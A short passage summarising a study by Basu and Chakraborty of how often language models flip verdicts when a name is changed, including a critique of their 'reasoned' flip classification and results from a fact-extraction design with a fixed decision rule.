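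Basu and Chakraborty used the explanations to check whether flips are random. They had another model compare the reasons given for the two verdicts, and classified 80% of the 140 flips as "reasoned" because the reasons differed in meaning. This doesn't rule out chance, because a model that randomly answers "yes" once and "no" once will usually give different reasons for the two answers.

They also tested a system in which the model only extracts facts, such as credit quality and job stability, and a fixed rule determines the verdict. The name can then affect the verdict only by changing the extracted facts, which an auditor can inspect. Flip rates across all three kinds of edit fell for seven of nine models, but GPT-5.2's rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it extracted the facts inconsistently.
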